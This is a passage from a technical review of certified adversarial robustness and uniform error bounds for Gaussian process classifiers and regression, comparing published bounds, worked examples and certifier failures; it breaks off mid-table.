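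| Dataset | Laplace: distance from reference | Expectation propagation: distance from reference | Robustness advantage of expectation propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic2D | 1.04 | 0.14 | About 5 times |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 | Smallest of the three |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | About 5 times |

The more accurate approximation was also the more robust one on all three datasets, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. The gain in robustness was about the same on Synthetic2D and MNIST, even though expectation propagation was over seven times closer to the reference on Synthetic2D and only 1.6 times closer on MNIST. The hyperparameters may also have differed, because each approximation gives its own estimate of the marginal likelihood.

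Robustness also improved as the number of optimisation steps for the hyperparameters rose from 10 to 40 and then 100. The paper contrasts this with deep learning, where researchers had reported the opposite, and suggests that more training calibrates the hidden mean and variance better. A simpler possible explanation is that training lengthened the length-scales. This would make the hidden function flatter and so reduce the effect of any disturbance, whether or not the model became more accurate.

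The 2022 version also examined sparse GPs, and Patanè and colleagues concluded that robustness increases with accurate posterior estimation. This is not always true, because a sparse GP with no inducing points returns the prior everywhere. No disturbance changes its prediction, even though its posterior is as inaccurate as possible. Robustness figures for different approximations are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of each model.

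The image results cover only changes to selected pixels. Of the 196 pixels in each image, the four-point comparison allowed changes to ten chosen by SIFT in one image and to the three with the shortest length-scales in the other. The comparison of training methods changed only the most influential SIFT feature. These guarantees do not cover an attacker who can alter the whole image, and the MNIST figures are not comparable with those for Synthetic2D and SPAM, where every input could change.

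The 2020 paper also used the bounds to explain predictions. For each input, it compared how far the class probability could move when that input increased and when it decreased. On one image of a 3, this picked out a patch on the left that would turn the digit into an 8. Whitening the patch lowered the model's probability for 3 from 0.58 to 0.40. The paper also tested LIME, a popular tool that explains a classifier by fitting a linear model near an input. On Synthetic2D, LIME got the overall direction of both inputs' effects backwards. The bounds gave similar results to LIME for small disturbances and the correct direction for large ones.

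### How a certificate can be wrong

The simplest mistake is to certify a label using the lowest probability the algorithm has found instead of the lower bound on the true minimum. Suppose the algorithm stops at a tolerance of 0.02 and the lowest probability it has found is 0.505. The true minimum could be as low as 0.485, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the label is not certified. The lower bound must also account for the tolerances of the solvers used inside each step.

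Rounding errors can invalidate the upper bound on the variance, and they are hard to notice. The bound depends on the matrix (K + σ²I)⁻¹ having only positive eigenvalues, which is true in exact arithmetic. With a thousand strongly correlated training points, an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 10⁻¹⁰, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K + σ²I can differ by a factor of 10¹³. Double-precision arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, so perhaps three remain reliable. The computed inverse may then have negative eigenvalues, which would make the variance problem non-convex, and a solver could return a bound that is too small. A noise variance of 0.01 reduces the factor to 10⁵ and makes this much less likely.

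Such errors can invalidate most of a neural-network certifier's guarantees. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a published program that computes an upper limit on how quickly the difference between two class scores can change with the input. The program certifies a label if the winning class leads by more than that limit times the size of the disturbance. The researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then computed limits that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of L2 length 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

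A second bug made the program certify any output whose class scores were all equal, at every disturbance size. An attacker who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such an output. Floating-point rounding could also reduce the computed limit to zero in networks with very small weights. The method for estimating the limits was also unsound in principle, because it relied on an approximation that can fall below the true value.

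Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and had a program verifier check its code against a formal definition of robustness. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, although they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. A GP certifier could be built in the same way, but formally verifying code takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. A much easier safeguard is to run strong attacks inside certified regions. A single successful attack proves that the certifier is wrong, though failed attacks don't prove that it is correct.

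A classifier's certificate also covers only the approximate posterior. We can use it to predict what a system with the same approximation will do, but not to bound the exact class probability. If a separate argument showed that the approximate and exact probabilities differ by at most 0.03 throughout T, the approximate probability would need a lower bound of 0.53 to guarantee 0.5 under the exact posterior. Retraining the model, or switching from Laplace to expectation propagation, invalidates the certificate.

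Finally, T may be too large. The bounds may then be too loose to give a result in the time available, or the model may fail certification because it correctly changes its answer within T. For example, whitening one patch of an image can turn a 3 into an 8.

### Research since 2022

Few researchers have followed up this work directly. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, wrote that the susceptibility of probabilistic models to adversarial attacks "remains largely unexplored". That understates the earlier work on certificates for GPs and Bayesian neural networks, but this work has received little attention. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) discusses GPs in connection with robust optimisation, the search for settings that still perform well when disturbed. The shortage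 extends beyond GPs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robust classification as far from reach for large modern systems, and the theory for provable guarantees as even further behind.

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, look for a bound that needs no search over T. They fit a GP to labels of +1 and −1 and classify an input by the sign of a value drawn from its predictive distribution. Their bound on the probability that an attack succeeds depends on the kernel, the size of the disturbance and the distance from the original training point to the nearest one with the opposite label, so it is easy to see how adding or removing training data would affect robustness.

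The theorem assumes that the posterior mean at every disturbed input is positive and close to what a GP trained on just those two points would predict. This is a strong assumption. If a system classifies by the sign of the mean, assuming that the mean stays positive is the same as assuming that no attack succeeds.

The experiments used 90 ordered pairs of ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class and 150,528 input values per image. Each attack moved an image a distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in the other class, which was about 90 away on average. The bound did not always hold, because Maeshima and Otsuka calculated it as if the two-point prediction were exact. It is also weak in this setting, because at the average distance their formula gives a success probability between 33% and 50%, depending on the kernel settings, and a model with no information would give 50%. The kernels'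 length-scales were so short that moving an image by 10 returned the prediction most of the way to the prior.

Improvements to branch and bound itself have been more useful. In *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026) minimise the exact posterior mean with a method called PALM-Mean. In each box, it computes tight piecewise-linear bounds only for training points whose contribution could reach 0.01 there, and uses constant bounds for the rest. This saves computation on distant points, which have little influence under most kernels. A thousand points with constant bounds could still loosen the overall bound by as much as 10 in a large box, but this slack shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

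One test used a model of a chemical reaction with four inputs and 78 measurements. The other three methods in the table are general-purpose solvers, and all four had a ten-minute time limit.

| Method, on one processor core | Boxes examined | Time in seconds | Final gap between bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PALM-Mean | 110 | 33.5 | 0.10 |
| SCIP | 66,222 | 106.9 | 0.10 |
| MAiNGO | 609,292 | 600 | 3.52 |
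| BARON | 45,861 | 600 | 21.81 |

PALM-Mean spent about 0.3 seconds on each box, nearly 200 times as long as SCIP, but finished sooner because it needed 600 times fewer boxes. On a harder two-input problem, it solved every case with up to 1,500 training points within ten minutes on one core. With six inputs and sixteen cores, it solved nearly all cases with up to 500 points.

These searches covered the models' whole operating range. A small region around one test point should usually be easier to search, so the method could certify a regression output, or a two-class label, for larger training sets than before. Tang and colleagues leave the variance, which is a double sum over pairs of training points, to future work, so class probabilities and multi-class labels still depend on the slower methods of 2020 and 2022.

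## Guarantees that cover the whole input space

A certificate for a region around one test point doesn't cover inputs outside that region. A spam filter certified as robust on 50 test emails may still be easy to fool on the next one. An engineer could run the search from *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* on every input as it arrives, but would not know before deployment how often certification would fail.

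No useful GP classifier can keep its label under every small disturbance of every input. With a continuous kernel, the posterior mean is continuous, so a classifier that assigns both labels within a box must have a mean of zero somewhere in that box, and a tiny change to the input there can alter the label. A guarantee for the whole space must therefore be weaker. It can rule out only the worst errors, limit the probability that an attack succeeds, or limit the average loss.

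### Altering a few inputs anywhere in the domain

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, consider an attacker who can change only a few inputs, but can move each of them anywhere in its permitted range. Such an attacker might put stickers on a road sign, or be a spammer who controls only a handful of features. They guarantee a minimum number of inputs that the attacker must change to cause a confident misclassification, in which the model goes from being confident in one class to being confident in the other. A self-driving car that is only 55% sure a light is green should stop anyway, so the dangerous change is from 99% sure the light is red to 99% sure it is green.

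The paper defines confidence using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent function's posterior mean across the training points. A confident misclassification must cross the gap between these two values. The paper does not use a fixed probability threshold because a designer could flatten the model until no input reached it.

The proof starts from the mean as a weighted sum of kernel values, μ(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The squared exponential kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate. If the attacker moves coordinate j from a to b, the mean therefore changes by

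Σᵢ tᵢ [kⱼ(b, xᵢ) − kⱼ(a, xᵢ)] k₋ⱼ(x, xᵢ),

where kⱼ is the factor for coordinate j and k₋ⱼ is the product of the others. Let βᵢ be the largest value that tᵢ[kⱼ(b, xᵢ) − kⱼ(a, xᵢ)] can take for any a and b in the permitted range. The change is then at most the maximum of Σᵢ βᵢ k₋ⱼ(x, xᵢ), which depends only on the coordinates that the attacker left alone.

That sum is made up of Gaussians, and a grid search can bound its maximum. If the grid has spacing h in d dimensions and the length-scale is ℓ, the true maximum is at most exp(h²d/8ℓ²) times the highest value on the grid, because a sum of such Gaussians cannot have a sharper peak than a single one. With two dimensions and a spacing of half a length-scale, the correction is about 6%. Images have too many dimensions for a grid, so the algorithm projects the training points onto a few principal components. Projection never moves points further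 apart, so it can increase the value of each Gaussian but not reduce it. This argument requires positive weights, so the algorithm first merges each negative Gaussian with a nearby positive one into a single positive Gaussian that lies above their sum.

The bound is still loose because a and b are chosen separately for each training point. In the paper's illustration, four well-separated hills stand in a row along coordinate j. The mean can rise by only about 1 along that row, but the bound is 4. Cutting the range into three slices and bounding each possible path between slices separately gives a bound below 1.5 for the path from the first slice to the last. The computation grows with the square of the number of slices.

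Each single-input bound holds from any starting point, so an attacker who alters m inputs one after another can change the mean by at most the sum of the m largest bounds. On the credit-approval data, which have 14 inputs and a gap of 2.132, slicing improves the guarantee.

| Slices per input | Most that one input can change the mean | Most that two can | Inputs the attacker must alter | Time in seconds |
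| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.48 | 4.96 | At least 1 | 49 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 4.09 | At least 2 | 53 |
| 100 | 1.88 | 3.68 | At least 2 | 335 |

### How strong the reported guarantees are

Smith and colleagues compared the GP with logistic regression, whose robustness is easy to calculate because each input has a single coefficient. A guarantee that at least one input must change to alter the prediction gives no protection, since every perturbation changes at least one input.

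| Data | Inputs | GP accuracy | GP guarantee | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 3 and 5, reduced to 8 × 8 | 43 | Over 80% | 3 | 2, with 70% accuracy |
| MNIST 0 and 1, full size | 475 | 90.5% to 100% | 15 to 76, depending on length-scale | Not reported |
| Synthetic, not linearly separable | 8 | 96% | 2 | Accuracy no better than chance |
| Credit approval, 100 training points | 14 | Fairly high | 3 | 1 |
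| Spam | 57 | Over 85% | 1 | 1 |
| Banknotes | 4 | Varies with length-scale | 2 for some length-scales | 1 |

The two thresholds for a "confident" prediction can be close together. On the synthetic data, the gap between them was only 0.321. If the thresholds were symmetric about zero, and ignoring the variance, this would correspond to class probabilities of about 46% and 54%. For the full-size digits, at the length-scale that gave 76 pixels, the gap was 4.916, or roughly 8% to 92% under the same assumptions. Using fixed probabilities of 5% and 95% instead would require a gap of 5.89 in the hidden value under the logistic function. The paper's illustration gives 2.94, which is only the distance from 50% to 95%.

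Attacks show how much of the change allowed by a bound can actually occur. For one model of the digits 0 and 1, the bound showed that at least three pixels had to change, and an attack on 470 confidently classified images succeeded with five, so the true minimum is between three and five. On the synthetic data, the bound on the change from altering one input was 0.220, and the largest change found by brute-force search was 0.144. An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019), gives a three-input example with a gap of 3.97. The bound for changing two inputs was 3.94, slightly less than the gap, which proves that all three must change. The largest change in a million trials was 3.49.

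Simpler models usually had stronger guarantees. On the credit data, a sparse GP with two inducing points was 79% accurate, and an attack would have to alter at least two inputs. With six inducing points, accuracy rose to 82% but the guarantee fell to one input. A search over five million pairs of points confirmed that altering one input was enough. For separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, however, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the largest number tested.

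The algorithm ignores the posterior variance. This is safe for a move between thresholds on opposite sides of 0.5, because variance pulls the class probability towards 0.5, so if the averaged probability is above 95%, the probability at the mean is too. Smith and colleagues argue that including the variance can only make changes smaller, but a rise in variance alone can lower the probability. The bound therefore can't be used to work out how far an attacker could reduce the model's confidence.

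The method also handles only two classes and kernels with the same length-scale in every direction. It approximated the rougher exponential kernel with a sum of seven squared exponentials. On a reduced MNIST task, the resulting single-pixel bound was 5.744, which was larger than the gap of 3.182 and so guaranteed nothing. The squared exponential model had a bound of 1.88, smaller than its gap of 2.439.

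### Bounding the probability that an attack succeeds

The bound of Maeshima and Otsuka compares the trained model with a GP that has seen only x₁, a training input labelled +1, and x₂, the nearest one labelled −1. An attack moves x₁ to x* and succeeds if the value drawn there is negative. Write a = k(x₁, x*), b = k(x₂, x*) and c = k(x₁, x₂). With noise-free labels and a kernel scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, the two-point GP has mean and variance

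m = (a − b)/(1 − c)

v = 1 − (a² + b² − 2abc)/(1 − c²).

The theorem assumes that the full model's mean at x* is within ε of m. The full model's variance cannot exceed v, since extra data never raise it. Together these give

P(attack succeeds) ≤ Φ(−(m − ε)/√v), provided that m > ε.

Suppose the length-scale is 1, the two points are 2 apart, and the attacker moves 0.5 from x₁ towards x₂. The bound is 6% if ε = 0 and 10% if ε = 0.1. If the points are 1 apart, the same step reaches the midpoint and the probability is 50%. If they are 4 apart, it is 3%, and moving x₂ further away barely lowers it, because most of the remaining risk comes from the variance at x*.

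The closest pair of training points with different labels gives one figure for the whole dataset, so a single mislabelled near-duplicate would ruin it for every input. The length-scale matters even more. Doubling the length-scale in the first example lowers the bound from 6% to about 0.001%, and the formula includes no check that the data support the longer value.

This guarantee applies only to disturbed inputs at a fixed kernel distance from a training point, whereas the minimum number of altered inputs covers the whole space. A new email that resembles nothing in the training set is therefore not covered. The proof also uses an inequality between k(x₁, x*) and k(x₁, x₂) that is missing from the theorem's stated conditions, so anyone applying the bound would have to check it.

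A follow-up, described in ABCI's *AIセキュリティの研究* ("Research on AI security"), a project summary for the 2025 financial year, tries to make attacks harder instead of bounding them. The method is based on the idea that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface and adversarial examples lie off it, so it projects each input back onto that surface with a distance-preserving autoencoder. The summary reports theoretical and experimental evidence that this makes GP predictions more robust without degrading them on ordinary inputs.

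### Training against disturbed inputs

Both of those methods take a trained model as given. Sabanayagam and colleagues change the training, for Bayesian linear regression, where y = θᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The attacker can move x by a distance of at most δ, and does most damage by moving it along θ in whichever direction increases the error. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of one attacked example is therefore

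(|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖)² / 2σ².

If θ has length 5, δ is 0.1 and the original error is 0.5, the attack doubles the error and quadruples the loss. The robust posterior multiplies the prior by the exponential of minus the total attacked loss, and so favours shorter weight vectors. Because the attacked "likelihood" does not integrate to 1 over y, this is strictly a Gibbs posterior, which generalises Bayes' rule by allowing any loss in place of the likelihood. It has no simple formula, and the researchers sampled from it by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

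The certificate limits the average attacked loss on new data from the same source. It comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the expected loss of a whole distribution of models. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of n training examples,

expected attacked loss ≤ (A + log(1/β))/n + s²/(2(1 − c)).

Here A is a number computed from the training data that reflects both the fit to attacked examples and the posterior's distance from the prior. The other two quantities, with c now a new constant that must be below 1, are

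c = 2σₚ²(σₓ² + δ²)/σ²

s² = 2(cd − c + 1 + σₓ²‖θ*‖²/σ²),

where σₚ² is the prior variance of each weight, σₓ² the mean squared length of an input, d the number of inputs and θ* the true weight vector. This form applies when the attacker at test time is as strong as the one in training; another version allows them to differ.

The last term of the certificate does not shrink as n grows. In the paper's synthetic test, d = 5, σ² = 1/9, σₚ² = 0.01 and ‖θ*‖² = 0.5. With these values, inputs of mean squared length 1 and δ = 0.1, that term alone is 7.6. A model that knew the true weights would have an average attacked loss of about 0.69, so the certificate stays more than ten times higher than the achievable loss, however much data is used.

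The measured results are modest but better than the certificate suggests. With δ = 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary one on all seven standard regression datasets. The largest improvement was from 1.254 to 1.218, on data about the age of abalone. The gain was more than twice the standard deviation between runs only on that dataset and on California house prices. On undisturbed data, the robust posterior was slightly worse on five datasets and slightly better on two.

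These measurements are not certified. They used a prior variance of 1/d on standardised data, for which σₓ² is d, so the condition c < 1 would require a noise variance above 2, while the outputs themselves had variance 1.

### From linear models to GPs

Bayesian linear regression is a GP with the kernel σₚ² x·x'. PAC-Bayesian bounds also exist for other GPs, but they do not account for an attacker. Sabanayagam and colleagues state that nobody has defined an adversarially robust posterior for GPs in general, and the obstacles are substantial.

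A GP with a squared exponential kernel is equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many features. The attacker perturbs x, and the features are nonlinear in x, so the worst disturbance no longer has a closed form. For this kernel the features move by at most sδ/ℓ, but substituting that distance for δ would make the penalty infinite, because a function drawn from such a GP has an infinitely long weight vector with probability 1. The certificate also depends on the number of features, d, which is infinite here. A finite set of features would avoid both infinities, but the certificate would then apply only to an approximation of the GP.

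### Comparing the three guarantees

| | Smith and colleagues | Maeshima and Otsuka | Sabanayagam and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it limits | How few altered inputs can cause a confident error | The probability that an attack succeeds | The average attacked loss on new data |
| Where it applies | Every input in a box | Disturbed versions of training inputs | New inputs from the training distribution |
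| Main assumptions | Two classes, one length-scale, Laplace approximation | The full model's mean is close to a two-point prediction | A linear truth, Gaussian noise, known limits on the weights and inputs |
| What it ignores | Posterior variance, and errors near the decision boundary | Most of the training data, except through the assumption about the mean | How bad the loss is on any particular input |
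| Tightness | Often within a few inputs of the best attack, but sometimes no guarantee | 33% to 50% at the average distance in the ImageNet tests | At least ten times too high in the synthetic example |

For a two-class GP with a smooth kernel, the first guarantee is the most useful because its assumptions are easy to check and it holds for unseen inputs. However, it describes only the model, so an email that the filter misclassifies with confidence before any perturbation can still count as robust. The regression certificate is the only one of the three that compares predictions with real outcomes, which it can do because it assumes that the true function is linear with weights of bounded size.

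## Bounding the gap between the model and the true function

In the running example, with its single measurement of 1 at x = 0, suppose that the true function is

f(x) = k(x, 0) + 1.5 k(x, 5).

This function agrees with the measurement almost exactly. Over T = [4.7, 5.3], the posterior mean is nearly flat at zero, so the model passes any sensible test of mean robustness, but the true function is above 1.43 throughout T. If a machine fails when f exceeds 1, it fails at every point of T, and a certificate for the mean does not reveal this.

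A safety claim therefore needs a uniform error bound. This is a function η(x) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x in the domain,

where the domain contains all inputs at which the system may operate.

### From an error bound to a guarantee over T

When the error bound holds, f(x) lies between μ(x) − η(x) and μ(x) + η(x) at every x in T. The first expression is never below its own minimum over T, and the second is never above its maximum. So, for every x in T,

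min over T of (μ − η) ≤ f(x) ≤ max over T of (μ + η).

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however many points T contains. The guarantees for all regions in the domain follow from one event, so they hold simultaneously with that same probability. Unlike pointwise intervals, they remain valid even if an attacker or a controller chooses x after studying the model.

Subtracting an upper bound on η from a lower bound on μ gives a sound lower limit, which branch and bound tightens. In low dimensions, a grid search also works. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, bound how much the posterior mean and standard deviation can change between neighbouring grid points. Allowing for these changes makes the grid search sound.

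### Random functions and fixed functions

No finite dataset can bound the error without an assumption about f, since f could do anything between the measurements. Lederer and colleagues assume that f is a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian. They cover the domain with M balls of radius τ, apply a Gaussian tail bound at each centre, and add an allowance γ for changes between centres:

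|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) √v(x) + γ.

A finer grid increases M but reduces γ. M appears only inside a logarithm, so its increase loosens the bound only slightly, even for a very fine grid. The allowance γ requires a limit on the slope of f, which can come from a physical model or from the prior, though using the prior adds a small risk that the limit is wrong. In the running example, with δ = 0.01 and a domain of length 1, the bound is about 0.61 at x = 0 and 4.57 at x = 1.

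The other family of bounds treats f as fixed and limits its complexity. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, cᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The function at the start of this section has ‖f‖² equal to 1 + 2.25 plus a negligible cross term, so its norm is 1.80. The bounds in this family assume a known limit B on the norm.

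B already says a good deal before anyone collects data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x), and

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

With B = 2 in the running example, f stays between −2 and 2 and changes by at most 0.59 between x = 0 and x = 0.3. This is a deterministic robustness guarantee for the true function, but it depends on the value of B being correct.

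Neither assumption is a special case of the other. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, prove results under both and note that a draw from the GP prior has infinite RKHS norm with probability 1. The posterior mean does belong to the RKHS, as Scampicchio and colleagues explain, but functions drawn from the posterior do not.

The probability 1 − δ also has a different meaning for random and fixed functions. For random functions, it is taken over both the functions and the noise, so the bound could fail every time for a particular f if such functions are rare under the prior. For fixed functions, it is taken over the noise alone, and the bound holds with that probability for every f with norm at most B. A safety case usually concerns one machine with one unknown f, which makes the second meaning more attractive, but it applies to a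 narrow class of functions. Lederer and colleagues point out that the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, whereas draws from the prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, although draws that close may be improbable. A friction force that jumps when motion reverses satisfies neither assumption under this kernel.

### From Srinivas to usable constants

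*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, a 2021 paper, traces RKHS error bounds back to work by Wu and Schaback in 1993 on interpolating exact data. For noisy data, Srinivas and colleagues gave a bound of the form √β √v(x), with

β = 2B² + 300 G ln³(t/δ).

Here t is the number of measurement rounds, and G is the maximum information gain, the most information about f that any t measurements could provide. The constants are very large. In the running example, √β is at least 260, so the error bound at x = 0 is above 25, even though B already implies that f stays within 2 of zero.

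Engineers responded by replacing √β with a small constant of their own choosing. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, object that this discards the guarantee, which was the reason for using such a bound in the first place. Chowdhury and Gopalan had improved the constants in 2017 but still relied on the maximum information gain. Fiedler and colleagues observed that a controller needs the bound only after the data have arrived, so one can use what the actual measurements revealed instead of the most they could have revealed. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, state a bound of this type for a full GP:

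η(x) = [B + (R/σ) √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))] √v(x).

The real noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. R need not equal σ, the noise level in the model. The running example gives 0.57 at x = 0.

The main theorem of Fiedler and colleagues is missing a factor of 1/σ, which makes it unsafe as printed when σ is below 1. In the running example, it gives an error bound of 0.23. If f(x) = 2k(x, 0), which has norm 2, the error at x = 0 exceeds this bound more than 2% of the time, although the stated limit is 1%.

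Their experiments nevertheless suggested that theory could produce usable numbers. They generated 50 functions, drew 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy measurements for each, and checked whether the band around the posterior mean contained the whole function. For the squared exponential kernel, the multiplier of √v averaged between 4.20 and 4.88, depending on δ, close to the constants engineers had been guessing. The band contained the function every time when the kernel was correct.

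### Separating missing data from noise

Multiplying √v by a single factor treats a prediction far from the data as if measurement noise were the problem there. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, split the error into two parts. If h(x) = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x) are the weights that the posterior mean gives to the measurements, then

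f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) f(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) εᵢ.

The bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements had no noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most B q(x), where q(x)² = v(x) − σ²‖h(x)‖². The last sum is noise with a scale of R‖h(x)‖. A tail bound controls it at each point of a grid with spacing parameter ζ, and a discretisation term covers the inputs in between. The full bound for sub-Gaussian noise is

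η(x) = B q(x) + bR‖h(x)‖ + Δ

b = √(2 ln(4pZ/δ))

Δ = bR √(Lζ/2σ²) + R N L ζ √(2 ln(4pN/δ)).

Z is the number of grid points, at most 1 + r/2ζ for an interval of length r, and L is the steepest slope of the kernel. Setting p = π²N²/6 makes the bound hold for all dataset sizes simultaneously, which is necessary if the system keeps learning. For one fixed dataset, p = 1 is enough.

The running example uses B = 2, R = σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a domain of length 1. The steepest slope L is 0.607. With ζ = 0.0002, the grid has at most 2,501 points and b is 5.35.

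| Term | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of data, B q(x) | 0.020 | 1.590 |
| Noise, bR‖h(x)‖ | 0.530 | 0.321 |
| Discretisation, Δ | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Total, η(x) | 0.59 | 1.95 |

The GP's pointwise 99% interval has a half-width of 0.26 at x = 0, less than half the uniform bound. At x = 1 its half-width is 2.05, slightly more than the uniform bound. The uniform bound can be narrower there because B = 2 is a stronger assumption than the prior, which gives f(1) a 4.6% chance of lying outside [−2, 2] before any measurement.

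An engineer can also use the split to decide what to measure next. At x = 0, repeating the measurement would tighten the bound, but measuring elsewhere would not. At x = 1, most of the bound comes from the lack of a measurement there, so taking one would help.

Only the noise and discretisation terms depend on the type of noise. The table gives the noise term for each type, where ‖h‖∞ is the largest absolute weight.

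| Noise | What one must know | Noise term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Gaussian | Scale R | bR‖h‖ |
| Bounded | Limit m, standard deviation at most s | The smaller of bm‖h‖ and bs‖h‖ + b²m‖h‖∞/3 |
| Sub-exponential (heavier tails, such as chi-squared noise) | Parameters ν and α | The larger of bν‖h‖ and b²α‖h‖∞ |
| Variance-bounded | Standard deviation at most R | √(2pZ/δ) R‖h‖ |

The last version makes the weakest assumptions, but its bound is much looser because the number of grid points is no longer inside a logarithm. Even with the best grid, the bound is about 12 at x = 0 in the running example, where B alone limits f to 2. In such cases, Teutsch and colleagues suggest using a pointwise bound, which gives up the guarantee over T, or cutting off extreme measurements, which requires a limit on the size of the outputs. They also extend the sub-Gaussian version to correlated noise.

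The method has an advantage with large datasets. Fiedler and colleagues' second bound, for inputs fixed in advance, has a noise multiplier that grows with √N. With 1,000 measurements and δ = 0.01, that multiplier is about 34, while b stays near 7. In simulations with up to 1,000 measurements, Teutsch and colleagues found that their uncertainty region was smaller in every setting than that of a widely used 2013 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori. With few measurements, the √N bound was up to 7.5% tighter than theirs. A simulated control task showed the same pattern.

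The proof behind these figures makes two assumptions that can fail. First, it assumes that no column of (K + σ²I)⁻¹ has length above 1, but the length can reach 1/σ², for instance when an engineer repeats a measurement. For σ below 1, multiplying the second part of Δ by 1/σ² corrects this, and a finer grid offsets most of the increase. The value b = 7 above includes this correction. The running example does not need it, because the only entry of the matrix is 0.99. Second, the proof assumes that the inputs do not depend on the noise. A controller that uses its last reading to choose where to measure next violates this assumption. The log-determinant bound that Jagdt and colleagues state allows such choices.

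### The running example over T

Let the domain be [−0.5, 0.5] and T = [−0.3, 0.3]. The posterior mean, as before, ranges from 0.947 to 0.990. The error bound is 1.14 at either end of T, and the guarantee for the true function is

−0.19 ≤ f(x) ≤ 2.08 for every x in T.

B lowers the upper limit to 2. If failure means f(x) < 0, the model's prediction stays well above 0, but the engineer still can't rule failure out. About half of the bound at the ends of T comes from lack of data and most of the rest from noise, so the engineer would need several measurements near each end.

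With more training points, the bounds on quadratic forms from the earlier treatment of the posterior variance apply again. Write r for the vector k(x) and S for (K + σ²I)⁻¹. Then

q(x)² = k(x, x) − rᵀ(S + σ²S²)r

‖h(x)‖² = rᵀS²r.

The largest q over T comes from the same convex program as the largest variance, with S + σ²S² in place of S. Finding the largest ‖h‖ means maximising a convex function, so it needs the eigenvector method used to bound the smallest variance. It is quicker to use the bounds q ≤ √v and σ‖h‖ ≤ √v, which give η ≤ (B + bR/σ)√v + Δ, so one variance bound is enough. In the example, this shortcut weakens the guaranteed minimum from −0.19 to −1.36.

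A bound on the slope of the error can also cover T, because the error at x is at most the error at x* plus the slope limit times the distance between them. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in a paper on keeping partly unknown systems stable inside a chosen safe region, derive a slope limit from the posterior variance of the function's derivative. With one measurement the slope limit is 5.7, which allows the error to change by 1.7 over a distance of 0.3, while the RKHS norm alone limits the change to about 0.64. The slope bound becomes competitive only when the measurements are dense enough to determine the derivative.

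### Noise with a hard limit

Some sensors have a guaranteed maximum error, so the bound on the model's error can hold with certainty if that maximum and B are correct. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) limits the total energy of the noise, such as the sum of its squares, and assumes nothing about its distribution or independence. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends this to separate limits on each measurement, combinations of such limits, and functions with several outputs. The noise may be biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary.

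Their method asks for the largest value f(x) could take, given B, the measurements and the noise limits. For one output and a limit mᵢ on each error, the answer has the form of a GP confidence bound:

f(x) ≤ μ(x) + √v(x) · √(B² + Σᵢ mᵢ²/σᵢ² − yᵀ(K + D)⁻¹y),

where D is the diagonal matrix of σᵢ², and μ and v are computed with D in place of σ²I. The σᵢ are free parameters. Every positive choice gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the tightest bound that the assumptions allow. An optimiser that stops early therefore returns something loose but sound.

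If the measurement error in the running example is at most 0.1, then f(0) lies in [0.9, 1.1] and f(1) lies in [−0.87, 2.00]. The table compares half-widths, with δ = 0.01 for the probabilistic bounds.

| Method | Assumption about f | Noise | x = 0 | x = 1 |
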